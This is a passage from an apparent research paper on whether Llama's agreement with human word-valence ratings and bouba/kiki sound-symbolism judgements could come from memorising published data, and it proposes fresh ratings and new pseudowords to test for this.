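The possibility that Llama memorised the ratings matters little for the claim that it distinguishes pleasant words from unpleasant ones, because ordinary text is enough to learn that "grief" is negative. It matters more for close agreement with the ratings, because a memorised list would also reproduce the exact order of the words and the chance errors of one group of raters. For sound symbolism, the risk of memorisation is greatest with well-known items such as *bouba*, *kiki*, *maluma* and *takete*, because many descriptions of the experiment give the expected answers.

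New pseudowords avoid the second problem. For real words, researchers could collect new ratings with the same instructions and look at words whose new and published ratings differ. If a word has a published mean of 6.4 and a new mean of 5.8, a model that relies on the word's meaning should be no more likely to give a rating near the published figure than near the new one. If the model's ratings were closer to the published figures across many such words, it would probably have memorised some of them. The new raters should resemble the original ones in age and background, and the published list should be recent. A word's associations can change over the years, so a model trained on older text might match older ratings without having memorised them.
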